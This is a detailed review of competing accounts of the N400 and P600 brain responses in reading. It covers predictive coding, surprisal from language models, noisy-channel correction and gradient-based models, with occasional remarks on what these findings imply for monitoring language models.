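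Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues (2021), in *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension*, trained a similar network on short descriptions of someone entering or leaving a place and then going to something there. Its N400 estimates followed association and its P600 estimates followed plausibility, so it predicted a P600 for the equivalent of opening a menu in an apartment. Readers of that story had shown no P600 at the usual electrodes, but a regression on their data that isolated the effect of plausibility then found one there too.

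The late frontal wave after "They cautioned the trainees" is probably the most difficult result for this account. The network has one integration layer and produces one P600 estimate per word, so it can't distinguish that wave from the P600 after "drawer". Brouwer and Hoeks describe the P600 as a family of waves, so the account could be extended. But the frontal wave also weakens one of their arguments that the P600 reflects ordinary integration. They cite studies in which unusual but sensible sentences evoked late positive waves, and those waves were frontal too, so they may not have been P600s.

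### The N400 as integration

Peter Hagoort and colleagues have long held that the N400 reflects integration. On this view, readers retrieve the meaning of "socks" without trouble but can't easily fit it into a scene about bread. The P600 reflects work on grammar, such as repairing "throw" to "throws". The javelin sentences are a serious problem for this view, because a javelin that throws athletes should be very hard to integrate, yet these sentences don't evoke a larger N400.

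One way to defend the integration view is to suppose that readers analyse each sentence in two ways at once. *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension* describes the two analyses. One uses only the content words and picks the most plausible event, in which the athletes throw the javelin. It meets no difficulty, so the N400 stays small. The other follows the grammar and has the javelin throwing the athletes. The P600 reflects the effort of resolving the conflict between the two. Kim and Osterhout's explanation of the meal that was devouring the kids is one version of this account, and Hagoort, Giosuè Baggio and Roel Willems proposed another in 2009.

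In a 2017 paper, Brouwer and colleagues raised two objections. First, neither analysis of "The javelin has the athletes summarized" yields a sensible event, so there is no conflict to resolve and there should be no P600, but readers showed both an N400 and a P600. The second objection comes from a story that Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum used in 2005. A tourist checks in for a flight with a huge suitcase, and the woman behind the counter decides to charge extra for it. The story continues, "Next, the woman told the suitcase …". Neither analysis should yield a sensible event here either, so readers should show an N400 and no P600, but they showed a P600 and no N400.

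Hagoort has also changed his position, proposing with Baggio in 2011 that the N400 reflects both retrieval and integration. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, by Aurnhammer's group, supports dropping the pure integration view. The group added clauses that were related in meaning to a later word but had no grammatical or thematic connection with it, and these clauses still reduced the N400 to that word. If the N400 reflected only integration, the clauses should not have had this effect. Both the combined view and the pure retrieval view predict the result, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

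The best evidence for the combined view comes from timing. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* (2021) reviews studies in which a word's predictability affected the N400 first and its plausibility affected it slightly later, within the same few hundred milliseconds. This timing is hard to explain if plausibility matters only because plausible words are easier to retrieve.

The slightly larger N400 to "drawer" than to "trainees" is weaker evidence. Kuperberg's group explains it through retrieval, although it looks like an effect of plausibility. The verb "cautioned" leads readers to expect something alive that can move. Unlike "trainees", "drawer" lacks those features, so readers have more to retrieve when they reach it.

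The dispute is partly about terminology. According to *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400*, nobody has precisely defined "access" (also called retrieval) or "integration", and researchers have used "access" for at least four different things. Many experiments also can't distinguish access from integration. After "You never forget how to ride a …", "bicycle" is both more predictable and more plausible than "elephant", so a smaller N400 to "bicycle" supports either view.

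### The N400 as a change in expected meaning

Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland (2018), in *Modelling the N400 brain potential as change in a probabilistic representation*, do without separate steps for retrieval and integration. Their network has a vocabulary of 74 words and learns from sentences paired with events, as *A Model of Online Temporal-Spatial Integration for Immediacy and Overrule* explains. Each event is a list of roles and what fills them, such as a man, eating, eggs, a kitchen and breakfast. After every word, one layer of the network represents the probable event as a whole, including parts that the sentence has not mentioned yet. The N400 is the total change that a word causes in this layer, which Rabovsky and colleagues call the semantic update:

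N400(word n) = Σᵢ |aᵢ(n) − aᵢ(n−1)|

Here aᵢ(n) is the activity of unit i after word n. If three units go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the update is 0.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.9.

This way of computing the N400 is close to how Brouwer and colleagues compute the P600. Both groups measure how much a word changes a layer that represents the meaning of the sentence so far. So reproducing an effect in a network doesn't prove that the network's designers have identified the right operation in the brain.

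The semantic update also stays small when the roles are reversed. *Single-trial neurodynamics* groups this network with the accounts in which a plausible event can outweigh the grammar. After "javelin" and "athletes", the network already treats athletes throwing a javelin as a likely event, so "thrown" changes the estimate very little. A small N400 would then mean that the reader had temporarily misunderstood the sentence, whereas on the Retrieval-Integration account it means only that the word was easy to retrieve.

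Aurnhammer's group argues that the semantic-update model can't explain the effect of the unconnected but related clauses. As they understand the model, it captures expectancy but would not predict an effect of association alone. They reasoned about the model rather than running a simulation with it, so this argument is less decisive than their evidence against pure integration. The model also provides no estimate of the P600.

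### The N400 as prediction error

Nour Eddine, Brothers and colleagues (2024), in *A predictive coding model of the N400*, start from a theory of how the brain interprets any input, including images. In predictive coding, each level of the brain tries to predict the activity of the level below, and only the part it failed to predict passes upwards. Their network has levels for letters, for 1,579 four-letter words and for 12,929 features of meaning, with a layer of concepts on top. Each of the three lower levels has two kinds of unit. State units represent the current best guess about the input. Error units represent whatever part of that guess the level above did not predict. The network repeats the following steps 20 times for each word:

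1. The state units update, using the error from the level below and the mismatch with the last prediction from above.
2. The error units divide the new state by the last prediction from above.
3. The state units send a new prediction down to the level below.

Suppose a state unit has an activity of 0.8 and the prediction from the level above is 0.2. The error is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the prediction rises to 0.8 over the next rounds, the error falls to 1, which for an active unit means the prediction is exactly right. Nour Eddine and colleagues take the N400 to be the total activity of the error units for words and features. This total peaks at about the fifth round and then declines as the predictions settle, much like the N400 measured on the scalp.

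Brouwer's and Rabovsky's groups calculate the change from outside their networks, which never use the result to interpret the sentence. Nour Eddine and colleagues object that this leaves unclear why a larger change should produce a larger voltage. In their own network, error units are active parts of the system, so more error would plausibly mean more electrical activity. The higher levels also need the error to correct their predictions.

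A wrong or difficult word can still produce a small prediction error. After "The genie granted his third and final …", readers expect "wish". "Dish" evokes a smaller N400 than "claw", although neither makes sense. The network reproduces this because its prediction of W-I-S-H cancels most of the error from the letters D-I-S-H, leaving little to pass upwards. For the same reason, it takes longer to settle on "dish" than on "claw". A monitor based on this signal would react less to a wrong word that closely resembled the right one.

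The theory has some independent support. Wang and Kuperberg (2023), in *Better together*, recorded electrical and magnetic brain activity while people read stories containing plausible or anomalous nouns. Whether a noun named something living had no detectable effect on the strength of the response, but it did affect the spatial pattern of activity. This is the expected result if state units encode a word's features whether or not the reader predicted them, while error units mainly determine the strength of the response. Copeland and Payne (2026), in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, conclude that effects of context on the N400 are generally consistent with predictive coding, but some other effects of predictability in reading are hard to reconcile with it.

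The network can't yet simulate role reversals or semantic anomalies, the sentences at the centre of the dispute, because it doesn't work out events from a series of words. The researchers have to supply its expectations by hand. Smaller responses also peak earlier in the network, whereas the N400 peaks at a very stable time in people.

Nour Eddine and colleagues propose adding error units at the level of whole events. They cite magnetic recordings in which, during the N400's time window, unpredictable but plausible words affected only the left temporal cortex, while anomalous words also affected the left inferior frontal cortex. *Bottom-up and top-down propagation of residual information*, a conference poster from the same laboratory (Hansen, Yacovone and colleagues, 2025), also describes activity spreading from temporal to inferior frontal cortex between 300 and 500 milliseconds. Brouwer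 and Hoeks assign integration, and with it the P600, to the left inferior frontal cortex. If that region already responds to anomalies during the N400, some integration probably begins earlier than their account suggests, unless the two steps overlap in time.

### The P600 as a recheck

In the monitoring theory of Herman Kolk and colleagues, the P600 is a sign of checking. When a reader strongly expects one thing and finds another, either the writer or the reader has made a mistake, so the brain goes back over the input to see whether it misread something. Spelling mistakes support this view because they also evoke P600s, even though a misspelt word needs no grammatical repair and often has an obvious meaning. "Dish" in the genie sentence evokes a P600 too, and a reader might well suspect they had misread it.

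Monitoring theory originally held that the conflict was between a plausible reading and a grammatical one, so the "summarized" and suitcase sentences count against that version. A broader version avoids this problem. Nour Eddine and colleagues, citing 2009 work by Nan van de Meerendonk, Kolk and others, describe the conflict as a failure to find in time any interpretation that accounts for the input. A sentence about a woman talking to a suitcase would cause such a failure even if every analysis agreed that it was absurd.

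Wang and Kuperberg extend this idea, proposing that the reader then processes the word again, reactivates the earlier prediction and compares the two to find the source of the error. For example, a reader who sees "drawer" in the lifeguard story might check the letters again. If they still spell "drawer", the mistake is probably the writer's. In the latest version of the account from Kuperberg's group, from 2024, the P600 tracks the reader's growing confidence that the error is in the input and not in their own processing. This could help the reader adapt to a writer who makes many mistakes.

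On this account, "trainees" evoked no P600 because readers could make sense of the word. The account also fits evidence that late positive waves are most likely when readers have built a detailed picture of the situation, since without one a word has little to contradict. Other missing P600s are harder to explain. Kim and Osterhout's students clearly knew that something was wrong with the devouring tabletops, yet the verb evoked no visible P600. Supporters of rechecking, like supporters of Retrieval-Integration, have to say that the N400 hid it.

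Brouwer and colleagues found further evidence for hidden P600s when they measured the published curves from the studies that Van Petten and Luka reviewed. If semantic anomalies affected only the N400, the later part of the curve should be slightly more negative for anomalous words than for ordinary ones in about half the comparisons. It was more negative in only a small fraction of them. This suggests that late positive waves after anomalies are more common than the significance tests indicated. The result supports the rechecking and integration accounts equally, because a P600 should follow nonsense under either one.

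### Is the P600 a P3?

The P3, or P300, is a positive wave that follows rare or important events, such as an occasional high tone in a series of low ones. In 2014, Jona Sassenhagen, Matthias Schlesewsky and Ina Bornkessel-Schlesewsky argued that the P600 is a P3 that arrives late because it takes time to recognise a problem in a sentence. They found that the P600 in individual trials lined up with when people pressed a button to respond, as a P3 often does. In 2019, Sassenhagen and Christian Fiebach reported that the brain's responses to rare targets and to grammatical errors share a pattern that a classifier can detect.

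This view explains why the P600 grows when people have to judge each sentence, since the task makes errors more important. Wang and Kuperberg accept that the P600 and the P3 share several properties, and they note that magnetic recordings are less sensitive to the P3 than electrical ones. In their study, the two methods gave similar results between 300 and 500 milliseconds but different responses to anomalies between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. The later difference is consistent with a P3, though other differences between the methods could explain it.

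Lee Osterhout and Hagoort had already replied to an earlier version of the argument in 1999, objecting that two waves can look alike without having the same source. Osterhout's group had shown people words that were both ungrammatical and printed in capitals. The two positive effects roughly added up, which suggests separate processes. The strongest challenge to the P3 view came in 2003, when Stefan Frisch and colleagues found that patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, had a P3 but no P600 after grammatical errors. If the two were the same response, the damage should have affected both.

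The timing evidence also fits the view that the P600 reflects rechecking. Rechecking a sentence takes longer on some trials than on others, and people would normally press the button once they had finished, so a wave that reflected rechecking would also line up with the button press. The P600 probably includes some P3-like activity, especially when people judge sentences, but it probably includes other activity too.

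### Where the predictions differ

Three of the sentences already discussed distinguish most of the accounts. The table compares each sentence with its normal control, which for "trainees" is the expected word "swimmers". In the table, "N400" and "P600" mean that the response was larger than in the control.

| Account | "The javelin has the athletes thrown" | "The woman told the suitcase" | "They cautioned the trainees" |
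|---|---|---|---|
| **What researchers recorded** | P600 only | P600 only | N400, then a frontal wave |
| Retrieval-Integration | P600 only | P600 only | N400 and a late positive wave |
| N400 as integration, one analysis | N400 only | N400 only | N400 only |
| N400 as integration, two analyses in conflict | P600 only | N400 only | N400 only |
| Semantic update (N400 only) | No N400 | Not simulated | N400 |
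| Predictive coding (N400 only) | Not simulated | Not simulated | N400 |
| Recheck after a failed interpretation (P600 only) | P600 | P600 | No P600 |
| P600 as a P3 (P600 only) | P600 if the reader notices | P600 if the reader notices | Depends on how important the surprise seems |

The suitcase sentence is the clearest evidence against the view that the N400 reflects only integration, whether or not that view includes a second analysis. The Retrieval-Integration account explains the result because the story has already mentioned the suitcase, which makes the word easy to retrieve. A researcher can combine any of the table's N400 accounts with any of its P600 accounts. Kuperberg's group, for example, treats the N400 as prediction error and the P600 as a recheck.

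Words like "trainees" best distinguish the accounts of the P600. If the P600 reflects integration, it should grow whenever a sensible sentence makes the reader revise their picture of events, but if it reflects a recheck, it should stay small as long as the reader can make sense of the words. The results from the lifeguard story favour a recheck, provided the frontal wave is separate from the P600.

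### Error detector or by-product?

An error detector compares two things and passes the result to another process that can use it. A by-product of ordinary processing may be just as reliable a sign of an error, but only because errors make that processing harder. For example, a laptop's fan often speeds up when a program freezes, although nobody designed it to detect frozen programs.

In the Retrieval-Integration model, both responses are by-products. Brouwer and colleagues say that the N400 reflects the processing a mismatch causes and is not "a direct measure of the mismatch itself". They also treat the P600 as reflecting work that the brain does for every word. The N400 is also a by-product on the integration view. In the semantic-update model, the N400 plays no part in understanding the current sentence, though Rabovsky and colleagues suggest that it guides learning. Fitz and Chang (2019),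 in *Language ERPs reflect learning through prediction error propagation*, treat both responses as "side effects" of learning from errors.

Predictive coding treats the N400 as a detector of unpredicted information, not of mistakes. Its error units respond to both "trainees" and "drawer", and readers need that response to understand any new word. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* also explains the N400 through predictive coding and treats the late positive waves as functionally different.

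The P600 is part of a process dedicated to errors only in monitoring theory and Kuperberg's account. On the P3 view, another process has already found the problem, and the P600 reflects the brain's reaction to how important that problem is.

Each possibility has a different counterpart in a language model. If the N400 and the P600 are by-products, the counterpart is how much a word changes the model's internal activity at some stage of processing. The model would have no separate checking component, and removing the activity would damage its understanding of normal sentences too. Researchers could still measure the change, but it would also rise when a story introduced a new character or took an unexpected turn. If the N400 reflects predictive coding, the counterpart would be a signal of unexpectedness, with components that respond to whatever could not be predicted from the earlier text.

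If the P600 reflects rechecking, its counterpart in a language model would be a check that compares the new word with the model's interpretation so far and affects what the model does next. Disabling that check should leave the model able to understand ordinary sentences but less able to respond to faulty ones. Kuperberg's version would also require something close to an own-state check, because the model would have to determine whether the fault lay in the text or in its own processing.

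## Can one measure of surprise account for both responses?

No single measure of surprise has yet accounted for both the N400 and the P600. Surprisal from a language model predicts the size of the N400 well in most sentences, but its predictions are wrong for several of the sentences that best separate the two responses. Researchers have done better by splitting surprisal into two parts, or by comparing a sentence's literal meaning with what its writer probably meant.

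Surprisal would be a convenient anomaly detector for anyone monitoring a language model, because the model already computes a probability for every word it reads or writes. If surprisal explained both brain responses, there would be less reason to look for a separate checking component inside a model, since an overseer could watch the output probabilities instead. Any part of the brain's response that surprisal can't explain hints at what such a monitor might miss.

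### Surprisal and the N400

In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) recorded brain responses from 50 people as they read sentences from a set of 500, which paired each of 125 beginnings with four endings. For example, "On his vacation, he got some much needed" could end with "rest", the most common completion; "relaxation", which is related to "rest"; "sun", which is plausible but unrelated to "rest"; or "airlines", which is implausible. The related endings and the plausible but unrelated endings had the same average cloze probability, 2.3 percent.

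Michaelov and colleagues then tested which measure best predicted the N400 on individual trials. Surprisal from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), predicted it best. People's plausibility ratings came second, ahead of cloze probability and two measures of how similar the word's meaning was to the words before it. Adding plausibility or similarity to an equation that already included surprisal did not improve the fit. They conclude that the apparent effects of plausibility and association on the N400 may be entirely due to how predictable a word is.

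The fit was not perfect, because "relaxation" evoked a smaller N400 than its surprisal predicted, almost as small as the one for "rest". Readers may predict a meaning more than an exact word. *When Meaning Matters Most* supports this idea with two sets of recordings, in which the predictability of a word's meaning explained the N400 better than the predictability of the word itself. Probabilities from four language models did no better than that measure of meaning, though all four models were much smaller than GPT-3.

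The N400 also grows more slowly than surprisal. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* tested 30 combinations of language model and dataset. In 27 of them, surprisal raised to the power of 0.6 explained everything that surprisal and raw probability could. With that exponent, doubling a word's surprisal increases the predicted N400 by about half.

Better language models generally predict the N400 better. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) compared N400s from nine earlier studies with surprisal from the Pythia models. These models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and their surprisal was measured at stages of training from 0 to 300 billion tokens. The fit was poor and did not change during the first 2 billion tokens, then improved with model size and further training. The models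 learned most of their simple next-word prediction in the early period and became better at producing coherent text later, which suggests that the N400 depends more on meaning than on which words commonly follow each other.

This advantage does not extend to every measure of a reader's difficulty. After the first 2 billion training tokens, larger and longer-trained Pythia models predicted reading times worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that models resembling simple counts of short word sequences predict reading time best. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds a similar decline for fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. So even without considering the P600, the model whose surprisal fits best depends on what researchers measure.

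Michaelov and colleagues also acknowledge two awkward cases in which surprisal should be high but the N400 was no larger than normal. In one, John opens the menu after leaving the restaurant, and in the other, the meal was devouring the kids. In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020), two older networks gave "devouring" a higher surprisal after "The hearty meal was" than in either control sentence. Michaelov and colleagues point out that such networks predict the N400 less well than transformers do, but leave the question open.

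### Testing surprisal on the difficult sentences

*On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) examines this question using three German ERP studies that varied association and expectancy separately. Surprisal cannot fully explain both responses in such sentences. In the menu stories, "menu" would need the same surprisal whether John has entered or left the restaurant to match the N400, but a higher surprisal after he has left to match the P600.

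Krieger and colleagues obtained surprisal from three German transformers with 176 million, 876 million and 13 billion parameters. The usual test is whether surprisal significantly predicts the average voltage in a time window. It did so in both windows of all three studies, except for the smallest model's surprisal in one N400 window. But a predictor can pass that test and still get the differences between conditions wrong. They therefore also ran a regression-based ERP analysis with surprisal as the only predictor, reconstructed the curve for each type of sentence and compared it with the curve measured in readers.

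In a 2021 study by Aurnhammer's group, 40 people read sentences in which someone sharpened or ate an axe, after a clause about stacking wood or watching a film. Both the strange verb and the unrelated clause enlarged the N400, but only the strange verb enlarged the P600. Surprisal from the two larger models reproduced the N400 pattern fairly well, although the largest model predicted almost no effect of the clause when the verb was "sharpened". The same two models predicted a P600 for eating an axe, but wrongly predicted that it would be slightly larger after the film than after the wood. The smallest model's surprisal predicted almost no differences in the P600.

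In the menu experiment (Delogu and colleagues, 2019; 26 readers), the smallest model gave "menu" almost the same surprisal whether John had entered or left the restaurant. It therefore correctly predicted no difference in the N400, but only because its surprisal barely reflected the anomaly. The largest model gave "menu" a higher surprisal after John had left, in line with people's judgements, and so wrongly predicted a difference in the N400. None of the models adequately predicted the P600 in the two implausible stories, even after Krieger and colleagues had corrected the recordings for component overlap.

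In a 2023 study by Aurnhammer's group, 30 people read stories that repeated "tourist" several times before someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The repetition removed any difference in the N400, but the P600 grew with each step in implausibility, from "dismissed" to "weighed" to "signed". The two larger models wrongly predicted a larger N400 for both strange verbs. All three models gave the strange versions a higher surprisal than the normal one, but none reproduced the increase from "weighed" to "signed", and the largest model gave "tourist" a higher surprisal after "weighed" than after "signed".

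Krieger and colleagues conclude that association distorts surprisal, especially in smaller models. A word related to the context gets too high a probability even when it doesn't fit. This helps surprisal match the N400, which association also reduces, but makes it a worse measure of expectancy. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since a man who has been stacking wood probably is more likely to sharpen an axe than one who has been watching a film. The higher probability for "axe" is harder to defend when the verb is "eat" instead of "sharpen".

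They also argue that the P600 is a better index of true surprisal than the N400, as Brouwer and colleagues proposed in 2021. But the unexpected words in all three studies were also implausible. "Trainees" in the lifeguard story was unexpected but sensible, and it evoked no P600, provided the frontal wave is a separate response. The P600 may therefore depend on whether a word makes sense and not only on how improbable it is. Direct evidence that surprisal predicts the P600 is mixed. Krieger and colleagues recount that Stefan Frank's group found no such effect in 2015 with older kinds of language model, but Andrea de Varda's group found one in 2023 when it applied GPT models to the same recordings.

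The contamination should shrink as models grow. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, find that larger models are less sensitive to which words tend to occur together. The best current models are far stronger than a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, so their surprisal is probably closer to true expectancy. That would make them better at spotting a menu in the wrong place, but their surprisal would match the N400 in the menu stories less well. This needn't contradict Michaelov and Bergen's results, because in most sentences the expected words are also the related ones.

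### Splitting surprisal in two

If one number cannot match both responses, two parts of that number might. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, assume that a reader takes in a word gradually. At first the reader has only an expectation. Then comes a rough impression that mixes the expectation with what is on the page, and finally the exact word. Li and Futrell describe each stage by a representation policy, which gives the probability that the reader takes the word x on the page to be some word w, given the context c:

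p_λ(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) · e^(−λ·d(w, x))

Here p₀ is what the reader expected before seeing the word, and d is how far apart w and x are in spelling and meaning. The number λ sets how closely the reader has processed the word. When λ is 0, the reader relies on expectation alone. As λ grows without limit, the only remaining possibility is the word on the page. A moderate λ gives the rough impression, which Li and Futrell call the shallow representation.

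To measure how far the reader's beliefs have moved, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w) / q(w)]

The two parts of surprisal are then

shallow surprisal: A = D(p_λ ‖ p₀)

deep surprisal: B = D(p_∞ ‖ p₀) − D(p_λ ‖ p₀)

Since p_∞ gives all its probability to the actual word, D(p_∞ ‖ p₀) equals −ln p₀(x | c), the word's ordinary surprisal. A and B therefore add up to surprisal. Li and Futrell propose that the N400 is proportional to A and the P600 to B.

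As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader of "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing …" considers only three possible next words, giving "anecdote" a probability of 0.98 and "antidote" and "hearse" 0.01 each. Suppose also that the distance between "anecdote" and "antidote" is 3, the distance from "hearse" to each of them is 10, and λ is 1.

If the page has "antidote", the formula gives "anecdote" a weight of 0.98 × e⁻³, or about 0.049, and "antidote" a weight of 0.01. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.83 and 0.17. The reader's first impression is still mostly "anecdote", so their beliefs have barely moved:

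A ≈ 0.83 · ln(0.83/0.98) + 0.17 · ln(0.17/0.01) ≈ 0.3

The total surprisal is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which leaves 4.3 for B. The model predicts a small N400 and a large P600.

If the printed word is "hearse", the weight of "anecdote" falls to 0.98 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00004, and "hearse" gets more than 99 percent of the probability at once. A is then about 4.6 and B is less than 0.1, so the model predicts a large N400 and almost no P600. The two words have exactly the same surprisal.

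The real sentence comes from a 2021 experiment by Rachel Ryskin and colleagues. Li and Futrell took their expectations from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and calculated these averages for each type of ending:

| Type of ending | GPT-2 surprisal | Shallow part | Deep part | Readers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ("anecdote") | 5.20 | 0.53 | 0.08 | Baseline |
| Nonsense ("hearse") | 8.74 | 4.74 | 0.21 | N400 |
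| Nonsense resembling the expected word ("antidote") | 8.49 | 2.63 | 1.39 | Smaller N400, small P600 |
| Grammatical error ("anecdotes") | 7.53 | 1.05 | 1.79 | P600 |

GPT-2's surprisal is nearly the same for "hearse" and "antidote", while the two parts separate them in the same way as readers' brain responses do. (The parts add up to less than GPT-2's surprisal because Li and Futrell compared each sentence with only about ten possible corrections, which they had GPT-3 generate.)

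They also tested the idea on individual trials from Ryskin's experiment and two of Chow's. Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three, and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two. Total surprisal did not predict the P600 in any of them. The split could also explain why the N400 grows more slowly than total surprisal, since shallow surprisal can never exceed the total.

One weakness is that Li and Futrell chose λ separately for most of the experiments, by looking at which value between 0.6 and 2 gave the right pattern. For example, they used 1.5 for single sentences and 0.8 for longer stories because they reasoned that a rich story makes readers rely more on their expectations. This reasoning is plausible, but adjusting λ between experiments gives the model considerable freedom to fit the known results. The trial-level tests are better evidence because they test more than whether the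 model puts the conditions in the right order.

GPT-2's average surprisal at the verb was 5.50 for sentences like "which customer the waitress had served" and 5.49 when the roles were reversed, so that the customer served the waitress. People asked to complete the sentences had supplied the verb about a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second. A monitor based on GPT-2's surprisal would have missed the reversal, although it produced a P600 in readers. Newer models may well do better, but the example shows that surprisal can fail because the model's expectations are wrong, not only because surprisal is the wrong measure.

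Splitting surprisal into two parts also can't reveal an anomaly with low total surprisal, such as a false but predictable "Sydney", because both parts are then low too.

### Correcting what the writer wrote

Ryskin and colleagues explained their results with a noisy-channel model. A reader assumes that typing errors, slips and mishearings may have corrupted the writer's message, and works back from the sentence s to the message m that the writer probably intended:

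P(m | s) ∝ P(m) · P(s | m)

The first term on the right is how plausible the message is, and the second is how likely errors are to turn it into the sentence on the page. "An amusing anecdote" is a plausible message, and a small slip turns it into "an amusing antidote", so readers can easily correct the error. Ryskin's group measured how easy the sentences were to correct by asking people to edit them. The easier a sentence was to correct, the smaller its N400 and the larger its P600.

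Li and Ettinger (2023), in *Heuristic interpretation as rational inference*, built a fuller version. For each sentence, their model weighs the literal reading against one alternative that they wrote by hand. The first GPT model supplies the plausibility, and the number of letters and words that would have to change supplies the likelihood of error. The model picks the more probable reading and then estimates

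N400 = −P(target word | context in the chosen reading)

P600 = 1 − cos(chosen reading, literal reading)

The cosine compares the patterns of activity that another network produces for the two whole sentences. If the model keeps the literal reading, the P600 estimate is 0. In Ryskin's account, the relative probability of the correction determines the size of both responses, whereas in Li and Ettinger's it determines only whether a correction happens.

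Li and Ettinger used the sentences from the original experiments, so they could test their model on two conflicting results. Chow's group reported a P600 and no increase in the N400 for sentences in which customers served waitresses. Lara Ehrenhofer's group used the same kind of reversal, with bulls riding cowboys, and reported the opposite. Most theories predict one result for all role reversals, but Li and Ettinger's model reproduced both. Correcting the reversal increases plausibility more in Chow's sentences, which people rated at 24 out of 100 when reversed and 85 when normal, compared with 40 and 88 for Ehrenhofer's.

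Across nine experiments, the model matched all the N400 results and eight of the nine P600 results, using thresholds that Li and Ettinger chose afterwards. It wrongly predicted a P600 for "The dusty tabletops were devouring". The alternative they gave the model, "The dusty tabletops were devoured", makes hardly more sense, and they attribute the error to inaccurate estimates from their networks.

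Li and Futrell show that their formula becomes a noisy-channel model when λ is 1 and the distance d is the negative logarithm of the probability of the error, but they interpret the formula differently. A noisy-channel reader sees "antidote" correctly and infers that the writer meant "anecdote". Li and Futrell's reader hasn't yet fully taken in "antidote", which explains more naturally why the P600 comes after the N400.

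On either interpretation, the P600 depends on two readings of the same sentence, the literal one and a more expected one. A single output probability does not contain both. A language model with a counterpart to this process would need to represent both what the text says and what would have made more sense.

### The P600 as learning from error

Fitz and Chang's 2019 proposal keeps surprise at the centre but measures its consequences. When a neural network learns to predict words, it first computes its error at the output. It then passes the error backwards through its connections to work out how each one should change, a procedure known as backpropagation. Fitz and Chang suggest that the N400 reflects the error itself and the P600 reflects the error as it spreads backwards. For a word with surprisal S, they estimate the P600 as the sum of the gradients, ignoring their signs:

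P600 = Σᵢ |∂S/∂wᵢ|

Each wᵢ is the strength of one connection in the network's recurrent layer, which carries information from one word to the next. The gradient ∂S/∂wᵢ is how much the surprisal would change if that strength changed slightly. It depends on both the error and the activity flowing through the connection, so two equally surprising words can have different totals.

Fitz and Chang's network reproduced many P600 results, including the response to "The spoilt child throw", but it learned from a small artificial language. Frank's *Neural language model gradients predict event-related brain potentials* (2024) tested the idea on natural English. He trained a recurrent network on 1.4 billion tokens from the web and gave it 205 sentences from novels, which 24 people had read while he and his colleagues recorded their EEG. The first results seemed to support the idea. Words with higher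 surprisal evoked a larger N400, and words with larger gradients evoked a more positive voltage in the P600 window. By the end of training, surprisal and gradient size were no longer significantly correlated, so the gradient was not simply another measure of surprisal.

However, when Frank estimated the gradient's effect at each moment, it peaked at about 400 milliseconds rather than the 600 expected of a P600. A large gradient may therefore have reduced the N400, which could look like a P600 because the two overlap. Frank considers the result inconclusive. Sentences from novels contain few errors, so they may not have evoked many ordinary P600s.

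Li and Futrell used gradients from GPT-2 to try the same measure on sentences that do contain errors. It reproduced the order of the P600 effects in two of the studies they simulated but failed in the rest. One of the two was on grammatical and semantic errors, and the other was Kim and Osterhout's study of sentences in which meals or tabletops do the devouring.

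## Does the brain register errors that people fail to report?

The brain seems to register some errors that people don't report, though probably not all of them. When a sound distracts people just before a grammatical mistake, the mistake can still change their brain's early response, even if they then call the sentence grammatical. But when people overlook a wrong detail in a question that otherwise makes sense, researchers have found little or no sign of it in the brain response. The N400 also doesn't always indicate whether a statement is true, since a true statement can evoke a large N400 and a false one a small N400.

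### True statements that evoke an N400

In the early 1980s, the N400 seemed like it might reflect something like a consistency check. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, suggested that readers might monitor whether a sentence's claim is consistent or valid, and that the wave appeared when something disrupted this monitoring. They showed volunteers simple statements one part at a time ("A sparrow", "is not", "a vehicle") and asked them to judge whether each statement was true. The last column of the table describes the voltage between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the final noun.

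| Statement | True? | Related nouns? | Negative wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | No | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | No | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | Yes | No | Larger |

The size of the wave depended on whether the two nouns matched, not on whether the statement was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first understand "A sparrow is a vehicle", detect the mismatch, and only then apply the "not". Response times fit this order, since people are slower to call an ordinary statement false than true, but slower to call a negated statement true than false. A monitor based on this wave would have flagged the true claim that a sparrow isn't a vehicle and missed the false claim that it isn't a bird.

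Factual knowledge can affect the N400, however. Dutch trains are yellow, and in 2004 Peter Hagoort's group had people read sentences saying that the trains were yellow, white or sour. According to *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, "white" evoked a larger N400 than "yellow", and "sour" evoked the largest. A train could be white, so the difference between "white" and "yellow" must come from knowing what Dutch trains look like. The brain responded to the false word as quickly as to the senseless one. But someone who knows that the trains are yellow also expects to read "yellow", so the experiment can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of unexpectedness.

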